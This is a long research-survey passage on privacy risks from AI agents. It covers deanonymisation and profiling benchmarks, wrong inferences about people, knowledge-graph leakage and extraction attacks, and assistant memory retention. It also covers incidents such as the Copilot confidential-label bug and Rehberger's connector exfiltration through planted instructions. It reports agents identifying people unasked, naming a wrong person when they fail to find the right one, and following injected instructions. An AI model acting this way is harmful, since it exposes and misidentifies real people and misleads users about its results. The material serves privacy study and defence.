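*AGENTDOXX*, published in October 2026, was designed to provide a known answer for every transcript, which the real interviews lacked. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public information about people who had taken questions on Reddit under their own names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The best five of the 15 agent configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. On a subset of 143 interviews, masking the names of people, places and organisations reduced average accuracy only modestly,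 from 75.1% to 62.0%.

Three of the models named 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching the web, so they must have relied on what they had learned in training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability directly by showing models a single text, with no search tools or list of candidates, and asking who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

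The results depended heavily on how familiar the writer was to the model. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by people who had not posted there. It named none of the reviewers it had rated as completely unfamiliar. Ben, who has probably published very little, would be fairly safe in this test. But the test gave the model no samples of anyone's writing, and a company's mailboxes contain many.

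*Profiling for Pennies* starts with a person's name and employer and measures how much an agent can find out about them. Chen and colleagues profiled 30 computer scientists, with their consent. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system collected an average of 96 facts about each person in 21 minutes for less than $3. Of these facts, 93% were correct, which leaves about seven false statements per person. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all of them correct.

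Because researchers leave plenty of public traces, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers from varied backgrounds. GPT-4.1 found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, the system inferred a weekly commute between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which was stated in any single post.

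### Identifying people by accident

In all these attacks, a user or researcher wanted an identity or a profile. A company's read-only agent usually has a more routine task, so the more relevant question is whether it identifies people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink to find out.

Each case has two invented tables of ten records, one with identities and one without. Exactly one person appears in both. The tables share no name or customer number, but they have five kinds of information in common, two of them fairly distinctive. The clues concern personal habits (such as how often a customer asks for refunds), times and places (such as entries to a restricted area), or a mixture. There are 20 pairs of tables for each type of clue, and the researchers used every pair with three requests. The first is for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who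 write reviews spend more. The second is to find anyone who appears in both tables, and the third is to find a particular customer in the anonymous one.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Carry out an ordinary analysis | 5–10 | 0–5 | 14–16 |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 8–13 | 16–18 | 17–20 |
| Find a particular customer | 12–16 | 13–19 | 19–20 |

Each figure is the number of cases out of 20 in which the agent identified the right person, and the ranges cover the three types of clue. Without being asked to identify anyone, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases for two types of clue and in 14 for the third.

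Ko and colleagues made sure that neither table was enough alone, and the obvious way to compare reviews with spending is to work out which reviewer is which customer. But most of the work evidently didn't depend on this, because GPT-5 identified far fewer people than Claude and still scored 0.87 on average for completing the ordinary analyses, against Claude's 0.97. Linking records may have helped Claude a little. An instruction not to identify anyone nearly stopped the behaviour, but also made the work somewhat worse.

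A manager might ask in good faith whether unhappy employees work more overtime. An agent with access to the anonymous survey and the timesheets could match the two and report that the woman who complained about her manager worked 60 hours last week. The agent needed every read to answer the question, and no single file showed that this employee had written the complaint. A test like the one in *PrivacyPeek*, which looks for listed secrets in the data that tools return, would find nothing wrong.

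The evidence for accidental identification is still limited. It comes from 60 pairs of very small invented tables and three models from 2025. Identification may be less likely in practice, because real tables have thousands of rows, several people may fit the same clues, and an agent might calculate an average without looking at individuals. But companies also hold much more than five kinds of information about each employee, which could make identification easier.

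The systems an agent can read also hold lists of possible authors. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the names on the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy in attributing a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. A staff directory would serve the same purpose. In an early run of the same study, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. The researchers had not meant to supply that clue, and they ran most of their later tests without Claude Code to keep account details out of the model's context.

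### How often the name is wrong

A list of identified people is of little use unless someone can check it. In the Netflix and InferLink tests, the researchers knew the right answers because they had built them into the tests. Desai and colleagues had the conference's own records, because one of them had helped run it. Lermen and colleagues relied on links that people had published themselves. These links give reliable answers, but the people who post them are unusual, since someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide.

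For the AOL histories and Anthropic's interviews, the researchers could only judge whether the evidence fitted. Li's agent reported very high confidence in seven matches, and Li rejected one because the interviewee's project was probably not yet published. Lermen and colleagues rejected two of their agent's 11 names because parts of the interviews contradicted them. Some of the matches they accepted may also be wrong. Ko and colleagues could check more reliably for a set of ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 people. Their agent named one person from 30 conversations, and they knew the name was right.

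Newer models are often good at judging when they are right. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. In *AGENTDOXX*, 18% to 45% of the names proposed by the six strongest configurations with web access were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they gave with high confidence. An attacker could therefore keep the confident answers and discard the rest. An employer could do the same, but might not discard a low-confidence name if it was the only one the agent offered.

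These figures also depend on how many of the anonymous people could be found at all. Suppose a system finds the right person for half of the profiles that have a match, gives a wrong name for another 3% of them, and gives a name for 2% of the profiles that have no match. With 10,000 profiles, the results would be:

| Profiles that have a match | Right names | Wrong names | Share of names that are right |
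|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 210 | 70% |
| 100 | 50 | 201 | 20% |
| 10 | 5 | 200 | 2% |

The system is the same in every row. Most experiments resemble the top row, because the researchers chose people they knew could be found. The staff survey does too, since everyone who answered is in the directory. But an anonymous complaint about the company on a public website could have been written by a former employee, a customer or a competitor, so an agent that looks for the author among current staff may name someone who didn't write it.

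Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only 1 profile in 10,000 had a match, a cautious version of their system could find about 9% of the matchable people, with 90% of its names correct. This estimate is fragile because it must rest on the system giving no wrong names for the roughly 5,000 profiles without a match that they tested. Even one would have put the estimated accuracy below 90%. If the true rate were one wrong name per 5,000 such profiles, a test of this size would have a good chance of finding none, and only about 4% of the system's names would be correct.

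Software that misidentifies an author tends to name someone similar to the real one. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a test in which two models picked a paper's author from five experts on closely related topics. They were right about 40% and 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the task became easier when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. The person most likely to be wrongly blamed for an anonymous complaint is therefore a colleague with a similar job and similar grievances. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites an audit by Wyss and Overdorf in which the software tended to choose someone from the true author's demographic group when the true author was missing from the list.

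An agent that fails to find the right person may name someone else instead of reporting that it failed. In *AGENTDOXX*, the right name sometimes appeared in the search results but the agent did not choose it. In 81.6% of those failures, it named another specific person.

### Wrong guesses about people

Trait inference can go wrong even when the person's identity is certain. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, for example that someone was a software engineer, went climbing last weekend and had a cat that spilled the coffee. The models then did tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's flat. Between 35% and 49% of the claims they made about the person had no adequate support in the three facts.

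These percentages don't measure how often an office agent would be wrong. Asking a model to describe a flat it knows nothing about encourages it to invent details, and 59% of the claims in that task were unsupported, compared with 27% for the present. Sun and colleagues also counted a claim as unsupported when the model had guessed and happened to be right. Asking the models to check their own claims did not solve the problem. Qwen3-8B classified 13.0% of its own claims as unsupported, while the independent judge, another language model, classified 48.7% of them that way. In a pilot with only two invented people, most of the models kept adding guesses to a saved profile, and those that added the most almost never removed any.

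In the interviews for *Through Their Eyes* (2025), a study of what AI infers from people's videos, one group of participants thought that wrong guesses had no effect on their privacy and ignored them. Others believed the system would remember the errors and felt they had to correct them. The first group's view is reasonable if privacy is about access to the truth, because a false guess reveals nothing, but it can still do harm if someone acts on it.

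The employee who takes taxis to the street with the cancer clinic may be visiting her father there, and she may want shorter hours to look after him. If the agent tells her manager that she is probably ill, he might give an important project to someone else because of an illness she doesn't have. A correct inference would also harm her, because she would lose her privacy as well as the project.

A wrong inference is also harder to correct than a wrong record. The calendar, the receipts and the ticket are all accurate, so checking them would not reveal the error. European law has its own rules on inferred personal data, but the employee can only challenge an inference if she knows about it, and her manager has little reason to tell her.

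## Experiments on agent memory and knowledge graphs

The harm an agent can do by reading data depends largely on what it keeps afterward. If it guesses at someone's illness from a set of records, the guess may be lost when the session ends. But the agent may also save the guess, or save the records in a form that makes the same guess easier for the next person who asks.

The context disappears at the end of a session, but logs, the agent's saved memory, search indexes and knowledge graphs can remain. A search index stores passages of text, each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a program can find passages on a subject even when they use different words. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as "Ana, manages, payroll system".

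*Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes how agents keep compressing, merging and reusing what they have saved, and reports that nobody has yet certified a way to clean up the derived copies in a long-running agent.

### How a knowledge graph joins separate records

Suppose the woman who takes taxis to the street with the cancer clinic is Eva, and she has since filed a ticket to hand over her work from June to August. The company's agent builds a knowledge graph so that it can answer later questions without searching everything again. First, a language model reads the documents in short pieces and lists the people, places and things in each, along with the relationships between them. Each of Eva's three records produces one link:

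| Source | Link in the graph | Who could open the source | Why the company had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Eva, has private appointments on, Tuesdays | Her team | To arrange meetings |
| Taxi receipt | Eva, travelled to, Mill Street | The accounts department | To repay the fare |
| Handover ticket | Eva, hands over work for, June to August | The support desk | To keep her work going |

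At this stage the graph may show Eva as three different people, because the calendar belongs to "E. Novak", the receipt gives a staff number, and she signed the ticket with her first name. The next step merges mentions of the same person, here using the staff directory, so all three links lead to one entry. Software then finds groups of closely connected entries, and a language model summarizes each group.

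Months later, a manager planning summer cover asks who will be away and why. An ordinary search would probably find the handover ticket but not a taxi receipt from March, which has no obvious connection to the question. The graph system finds Eva and follows her links, so the model receives all three facts. If the model also has the information that there is a cancer clinic on Mill Street, its answer may be that Eva is probably taking medical leave, which is not stated in any document.

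The group summary can cause the same problem earlier. While building the graph, the model might write that Eva has regular medical appointments and is preparing for a long absence. The company now has this guess in writing, and a reader can't easily tell it from a recorded fact. A mistaken merge is just as hard to spot. If the company employs two people called E. Novak, the taxi rides may belong to the other one.

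### Losing the access rule and the purpose

Before the merge, the accounts department could see the receipt and Eva's team could see her calendar. The graph is a new store with its own permissions, and anyone allowed to query it can get links from all three sources. The original systems still enforce their rules, but queries to the graph don't go through those systems.

To prevent this, each link would have to store who could open its source and why the company collected it. The graph system could then leave out the taxi receipt when the manager asks about summer cover, both because he doesn't work in accounts and because the company collected the receipt to repay a fare. A summary based on all three records would have to follow the rules of all three, which might leave almost nobody allowed to read it. Even that would not be enough if someone is allowed to see each record but not the conclusion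 they support together, which database researchers had identified decades earlier as the aggregation problem.

Merging facts from different sources makes it harder to track who may see them. The fact that Ana manages payroll might come from both the staff directory, which everyone can read, and a confidential ticket. The graph can show it to everyone as long as the directory supports it. If the directory entry disappears, the ticket's stricter rule should apply. The system can make that change only if it kept a record of both sources when it merged them.

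Deletion requires the same record of sources. When the company destroys old receipts, as a legal limit on storage may require, it has to find the link that came from Eva's receipt and rewrite any summary that used it. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) addresses a related problem with agents' saved notes, treating authorisation as something that matters for as long as a memory exists.

### Extracting a graph by asking questions

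Someone who can't open a knowledge graph may still be able to extract its contents through the assistant that uses it. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared two graph systems, GraphRAG and LightRAG, with plain retrieval, which finds relevant passages and gives them to a language model. Each system held either 5,000 emails from the energy company Enron or 5,000 online doctor-patient conversations. A questioner with no access to the files then sent 250 queries about particular kinds of information and told the system to list everything it had found.

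The table gives the average share of the retrieved names and relationships that appeared in the answers when the model was Qwen-Turbo:

| Data | What leaked | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enron emails | Names of people and things | 10.2% | 73.6% | 49.7% |
| Enron emails | Relationships | 6.3% | 74.0% | 43.9% |
| Medical conversations | Names of people and things | 22.9% | 68.6% | 40.6% |
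| Medical conversations | Relationships | 12.6% | 72.3% | 31.2% |

These rates are shares of what the system retrieved for each query. Exposing the whole database was slower. In the medical graph, 50 queries exposed about 5% of all distinct entries, and 250 exposed more than 27%. The rates also depended heavily on wording. A vague request for the context produced only about 1% of the retrieved names, so the high rates require a questioner who knows roughly how such systems work.

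Liu and colleagues conclude that knowledge graphs leak more names and relationships than plain retrieval does, but less of the original text. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second, since plain retrieval hardly ever quoted the original text either. This may be because the questioner asked every system for names and relationships, not passages.

The graph systems mostly quoted text that a language model had written while building the graph. When the questioner sent 250 unrelated queries to the Enron graph, GraphRAG's answers contained 5,906 word-for-word excerpts, of which only 109 came from the emails. The rest came from the model's descriptions of people and their relationships. A filter that blocks quotations from confidential emails would therefore miss most of these excerpts, even though they describe the people in the emails.

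In *GraphSteal*, Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a whole graph, including the connections between entries. Their questioner starts from one name, asks about everything connected to it, repeats this for each new name and maps the answers. They tested the method on hospital records without patients' names and on Freebase, a public collection of general facts. Across two graph systems and three language models, it recovered 89% to 96% of the entries. A system whose agent moves through the graph step by step usually revealed only slightly less than one that looks up a whole neighbourhood at once.

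These figures come from pieces of the two collections. Gu and colleagues divided the hospital records into pieces centred on individual patients, and only 6.6% of the pieces had more than 5,000 entries. In those larger pieces, the method recovered about 64% of the entries. Errors build up as the questioner moves further from the starting point, and an entry with too many links doesn't fit into one answer. A company's whole graph would therefore be hard to copy, but that doesn't protect Eva much, because her part of it is small. When the questioner looked for a particular entry in the hospital data, it found 87% to 91% of the details, and at least 87% of the details it reported were right.

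Both studies measure how much a determined questioner can extract, not how much the people described are harmed. An Enron phone number already in the company directory counts as much as one an employee had kept private. The manager asks only one ordinary question about summer cover, and neither experiment would have counted it as an attack, even though Eva loses her privacy.

The researchers also chose what went into the graphs, whereas an agent that builds a graph as it explores would decide what to record. It might keep far less than these systems did or save its own guesses, and extraction studies cannot show which.

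### What agents save unprompted

The agents that Shahriar and colleagues tested sometimes noted down a secret they didn't need for their task. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test closer to exploration. It hides private facts in a user's working folder, in files with dull names, such as a half-completed loan application called "form". The test records whether the agent opens the file while doing something else, and then whether the fact passes into that user's saved memory or another user's. Because people differ about what is private, the test bases each invented user's preferences on one person's answers to a real survey.

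Commercial assistants keep a lot of what people tell them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the free versions of five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each and mentioned the details in ordinary requests, such as for help with an email, without asking the assistant to remember anything. After they deleted the conversations but not the saved memory, ChatGPT still had 80.7% of the details and Claude had 31.3%.

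The list of memories that users can inspect was often incomplete. ChatGPT's list showed 39.8% of the details, about half of what it had kept. Gemini's showed none, although it had kept 33.7%. A user who finds nothing about her health on the list can't conclude that the assistant has kept nothing about it.

Assistants also kept more when a user pasted text that happened to contain a phrase such as "remember this". Copilot's share rose from 39.8% to 65.1%. In the company example, a colleague's note that begins "Remember that Ben is off until May" could have the same effect. However, the researchers in the experiment pasted the text themselves, and an agent might differently treat a file it had found.

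Finally, Jarin and colleagues deleted the saved memory as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. In the accounts without such phrases, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, Copilot in 23.8% and Replika, a companion app, in 13.4%. Claude did so in 0.6% and Gemini in none, though Gemini revealed a few details when asked less directly. Some of ChatGPT's answers concerned a bowel disease and a visa approval, which it is unlikely to have guessed. But the results were erratic. Copilot's rate, for example, was only 1.9% in the accounts that had received the pasted text, perhaps because there were only two invented people.

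### Saved facts in the wrong task

A saved fact can be appropriate in one message and harmful in another. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the memories of ten invented people, about 147 facts each, and asked the models to write messages to recipients such as a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. GPT-5 classified each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each message, from the viewpoints of three types of people with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers counted only the cases where all three viewpoints agreed.

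Some mistakes were bizarre. One message told an emergency room about a bonus the patient's employer was withholding, and another gave a landlord the date a nurse lost her licence. More often the models chose the right subject but included too much. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office most of the financial facts it needed and some it didn't need.

The main measure is the share of a person's facts that a model revealed at least once in a message where they didn't belong. Across about 46 kinds of message, with five attempts at each, this share ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1%. GPT-4o's rate was low partly because it revealed less overall, including only 43.9% of the necessary facts.

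A measure of this kind has to rise with use because it is cumulative. With one attempt at each message, GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, but this doesn't mean that it became more careless. If an assistant has a 1 in 400 chance of wrongly revealing a given fact in each task, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 tasks is 1 − (399/400)^40, or about 9.5%. The cumulative figure is still the one that matters to the person concerned, because she can't take the fact back once it has been revealed.

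In separate tests, GPT-5 did reveal a larger share of the facts that were inappropriate for a task when Mireshghallah and colleagues added more of them to its memory and kept the number of necessary facts the same. An agent that saves everything it reads would therefore reveal more inappropriate information in later tasks, even if nobody attacks its memory.

In these tests, each model wrote one message and got no reply. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) used the same ten people for conversations between two agents, each with its own memories. One agent acts for the person, and the other plays the landlord or doctor and may ask for more information. Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed about 1.6% of the facts it should have withheld in one turn and 4.9% in six. But a larger Qwen model showed no such increase, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 1%. These rates are much lower than those in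 *CIMemories*, mainly because each covers a single conversation, while the *CIMemories* rates count everything a model revealed across dozens of tasks.

Sharma and colleagues argue that current systems that are better at completing tasks also tend to leak more. Among the seven models they tested, all open-weight, those that conveyed more of the necessary facts generally leaked more. The *CIMemories* results weaken this argument. GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B conveyed almost the same share of the necessary facts, 56.6% and 57.6%, yet Qwen revealed nearly three times as many inappropriate ones.

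### One agent over a series of tasks

An agent in an office would gather its own facts over several tasks instead of starting with a prepared list. For *PrivacyFlow*, Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) built 986 series of four to eight tasks in which an agent handles one user's email, calendar, notes and social media posts, with new messages arriving between tasks. They listed who may know each secret and designed every task so that the agent could complete it without telling anyone else.

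| Model | Tasks without a leak | Series without a leak |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.2% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.1% | 13.0% |

The drop from the first column to the second is about what repetition alone would produce. A series has six tasks on average, and if each independently has an 89.5% chance of going well, all six go well 51% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash's leak rate also stayed between 9.6% and 12.4% from the first task to the seventh, so the agent doesn't seem to have become less careful as it learned more about the user.

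Across the models, 86% to 92% of leaks occurred in tasks the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the work is finished would miss them. In a smaller trial, an agent that had to schedule a meeting about an employee's dismissal revealed to that employee that the company was secretly investigating them.

A recipient can also learn a secret that the message doesn't state. One agent mentioned a patient's "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money. The phrase is vague, but the hospital could find out what it meant from the patient's records. A language model judged whether each message revealed a secret, and it may have missed hints of this kind.

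Staab and colleagues counted only what the agents sent, posted or changed, so their series show how mistakes add up over time but not how much information the agents hold by the end.

### Facts split between sessions or agents

In most of these tests, the secret was already in one record, but Eva's medical leave is not stated in any single record. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to her case. It uses 288 invented histories in which a sensitive fact can be inferred from several sessions together, but not from any one of them. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment, later mentions a booking code, and later still comes across a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The user then asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list.

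The agent should be able to help without mentioning the counselling. The researchers counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the service, the place and the date, and connected them to the right person. Qwen3.5-9B disclosed the counselling in 22.9% of cases when given the full text of the earlier sessions. With six kinds of saved memory, the rate ranged from 5.9% to 13.9%.

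Saved memory led to fewer disclosures than the full history partly because some systems failed to store a necessary piece of information, or stored it but didn't retrieve it. When the researchers gave the model everything that each system had stored, disclosures increased for all six. Saved memory also caused some new disclosures. With one system, the model stated the sensitive fact in 15 cases where it had not done so from the full history.

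In a further test, Yang and colleagues took 207 cases and replaced the names and reference codes that connected one record to another, but left the service, place and date visible. The disclosure rate fell from 25.6% to 8.7% when the model had the full history, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with one of the memory systems. The model still had the individual facts, but could no longer tell as easily that they concerned the same person. Knowledge graphs deserve particular attention because merging mentions has the opposite effect, connecting each of Eva's records to her before anyone asks a question.

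The model in this experiment was small and completed the ordinary task in at most about a fifth of cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents a company would buy. The comparison before and after removing the connections is stronger evidence because the model and the tasks stayed the same.

A company might try to keep Eva's records apart by giving calendars, expenses and tickets to separate agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this kind of separation in 119 scenarios. In one, the first agent has a list of customers and their numbers, the second has the purchases made under each number, and the third has the health conditions the products relate to. Someone who queries all three can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

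When the agents simply reasoned about each question before answering, the questioner got the sensitive fact in more than 60% of cases. Agents based on two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused only 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. Patil and colleagues had given the questioner a correct plan of what to ask and in what order, so the questioner's success rate is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. A curious manager would have to work out the plan himself or have an agent that could.

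Refusing more questions also hinders people who combine answers for good reasons, such as to spot a duplicate insurance claim. The agent that holds the taxi receipts can't distinguish these people from those with harmful aims if it receives only a question about taxi receipts. It would need a record of what the same person has already asked the other two agents, much as Brewer and Nash's rule for financial analysts depends on which files each analyst has opened.

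## Incidents and data reuse in deployed systems

Most of the secrets in the experiments belonged to invented people, but commercial assistants handle real people's secrets, and a few cases involving these products have become public since 2024. One well-documented case is enough to show that a weakness exists outside the laboratory. But the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because a case becomes public only if someone notices it and has a reason to report it. For example, someone like Eva may never learn that an agent has guessed at her health.

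### Copilot and the confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the emails, documents, calendars and chats that the user can open. A company can label an email or file "Confidential" and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. According to Microsoft's documentation, a labelled item may still appear among an answer's citations, but its content isn't used in the response "or accessed by Copilot".

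In early 2026 this rule failed for two email folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Customers first reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was drawing on labelled emails, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). On 3 February Microsoft issued advisory CW1226324, in which it attributed the failure to a "code issue", and a week later it was distributing a fix. The rule was working again by the time Office365ITPros tested it. Asked about a fictitious "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an internal message but could not disclose the contents.

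The news site Bleeping Computer publicised the fault on 18 February, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails*. The first reports of the fault date from 21 January, but it is unclear when it began. Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations were affected. WFMD, an American radio station, noted that Microsoft had classed the problem as an advisory, which usually means limited scope or impact.

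Microsoft told ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). It said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content and had not behaved as intended.

### What a label protects when the user already has access

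Microsoft's defence is probably accurate about access. Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, and that person had written the affected emails. If Ana had emailed the personnel office about Ben's sick leave, Copilot could have summarised that email for Ana but not for the rest of her team.

But the label rule only matters for items the user can already open, because Copilot is not supposed to show users anything else. If that access made Copilot's use of an item acceptable, the rule would protect nothing. The claim that the data protection policies remained intact is also hard to accept, because Copilot did not follow the companies' settings, even though they were still in place.

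The rule can prevent users from disclosing confidential information by accident. When Ana opens a confidential email, she sees the label. If she asks Copilot for a payroll update to send to her team, she gets a paragraph based on several messages and may not notice that one sentence came from a confidential email. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 300 Americans showed that people supervising an agent often miss such details.

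The rule also prevents extra copies. Microsoft stores each prompt and response, with citations to the material behind the answer, and a company's administrators can search this history. A summary of Ana's email could therefore remain there after she had deleted the email. Copilot can also send Bing a query of a few words that may draw on the company's data. Microsoft removes the user's and company's identifiers from these queries, but a query could still contain a confidential project name. None of the reports of the fault describes this happening.

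A company may also have promised a client that no AI system would process certain documents. An agent that summarized them would break that promise even if nobody read the summary.

Opinions differ on how serious the fault was. CPO Magazine said it might be relatively minor if Copilot did not keep the data somewhere it could later leak from. Microsoft has said that it does not train its underlying models on Copilot conversations, which rules out leaks through training, but the conversation history is still stored. The OECD's incident monitor lists the fault as a direct harm and a violation of privacy rights, but the explanation in its entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls*, is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view. The reports establish that a safeguard failed but do not identify anyone who suffered as a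 result.

Such a failure matters more when an organisation has relied on the safeguard to justify broad access. The *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) for NHS.net Connect, an office and email platform for England's health service, told staff that Copilot could access everything they had permission to view except documents labelled "Official Sensitive", so it urged them to label documents properly. The fault affected emails, not documents, but staff who had read the policy would reasonably have expected the labels to work.

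Even without a fault, the label rule does not cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025 or files that a user uploads with a question, according to Microsoft's documentation. If Ana sends Ben a calendar invitation about his sick pay and labels it "Confidential", the rule does not stop Copilot from reading it.

### Access that nobody meant to give

Microsoft's defence is even weaker when people have permissions they shouldn't have. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan for her job to end in February.

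Brenda is fictional, but many real employees can also open far more than anyone intended, because a site is shared with the whole company, a link is public, or nobody has reviewed a group's membership in years. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks when a company introduces Copilot. In the sketch, Brenda was technically authorised to see the restructuring plan, so Microsoft's defence of the email fault would apply to her case too.

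As with anonymous data, the effort of searching used to give some protection. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told John that designers of permission systems had assumed "enough friction would deter overly curious humans", whereas agents do not get tired or frustrated. A permission that was harmless for years can therefore become dangerous without anyone changing it.

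Bargury also said that his company, Zenity, had seen many cases in which agents revealed important information to employees who should not have had access to it. He is well placed to see such cases, but Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, and "many" does not show how common they are. Companies that discover oversharing also have little reason to publicise it.

### Read-only connectors that pass data to each other

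In the Copilot cases, data from inside the organisation went to one of its own employees. An agent connected to several services can also carry data between them, even if it can only read from each.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in 2025 with ChatGPT's Deep Research, a mode in which an agent investigates a question on its own, often for more than ten minutes. In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, he explains that OpenAI let users add their own connectors to outside data only if the connectors offered exactly two functions, "search" and "fetch". This restriction kept the agent away from tools that could directly change or delete data.

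As with a web search, whoever runs a connector receives the text of each query. Rehberger built a connector that recorded every query and attached it to ChatGPT alongside Linear, an issue tracker for software teams. He then asked ChatGPT for a table of all open issues and their status. While preparing the table, the agent sent sensitive information from the Linear tickets to his server. One query contained details of a live service and login credentials that the agent had collected from more than one ticket.

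Rehberger planted instructions to make a leak more likely, so his test does not show how often an agent would send credentials without them. But data could also move between sources without an attack. Rehberger quotes OpenAI's documentation, which stated that ChatGPT could use relevant information from connectors in its web searches. Gurung and colleagues later measured how much an observer could learn from such searches when nobody had planted instructions.

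The company looking for its payroll team could have the same problem. Suppose its agent can search both the support tickets and the payroll software supplier's help database. To check whether a fault is known, the agent might search the supplier's database for "sick pay wrong since March" and add Ben's name. The ticket system correctly released a ticket to an authorised user, and the supplier's database correctly answered a search, but neither system can detect that information about Ben's health has moved from one to the other.

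The restriction to searching and fetching was still useful. One Linear ticket contained an old instruction that Rehberger had written to test a different agent and then forgotten. ChatGPT came across it and apparently began to look for a way to post a message in Slack, a workplace chat service. Its custom connectors offered only "search" and "fetch", so it could not post a message through them.

Rehberger recommends against combining sensitive sources with untrusted ones in the same research session. He also points out that users can inspect the agent's queries in an activity panel. The panel helps users investigate afterwards, but few people will watch it for ten minutes, and the other service may already have received a query by the time it appears there.

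### Recall and the stored screen

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that saves a screenshot every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search for anything they have seen. Recall is a search tool, not an agent, and it doesn't change the documents it records. But it makes a second copy of nearly everything the user reads, including messages that the sender later deletes.

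Microsoft emphasised that Recall's screenshots stayed on the user's computer. Security researchers who examined early versions found the text extracted from them in an ordinary database that other software running under the same account could read. Kevin Beaumont drew attention to the weakness, and Alexander Hagenah published a program that collected the stored data. Recall would already have gathered and indexed months of activity, so a thief who got malware onto the computer would not have had to search through years of emails and documents.

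In June 2024, after public criticism, Microsoft made the feature opt-in and postponed its release. The redesigned version encrypts the pictures, requires users to confirm their identity before searching them, and is designed to leave out passwords and card numbers. Microsoft made it generally available in April 2025. Researchers found the weakness before the launch, so the case is evidence of a serious danger, not of an actual theft.

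These changes protect the user much more than they protect someone whose message appears on the user's screen, because only the user decides whether to turn Recall on. If Ben sends a colleague a message that disappears after a day, Recall may keep a picture of it for much longer. In May 2025 the messaging service Signal began, by default, to block Windows from capturing its desktop app. This protects people who write to Signal users on Windows, but a sender can't add the same protection to an ordinary email.

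### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A court can also require a company to keep data for longer than it promised. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for its users. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (quoted in *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). OpenAI normally removes a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it, but the order required OpenAI to keep it.

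OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, objected that the demand "fundamentally conflicts with the privacy commitments we have made to our users", according to Windows Report's *OpenAI is fighting back The New York Times' data preservation demand*. Willison thought that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not override. The publishers also had a legitimate interest in preserving the conversations, since they could not use deleted ones to prove their case.

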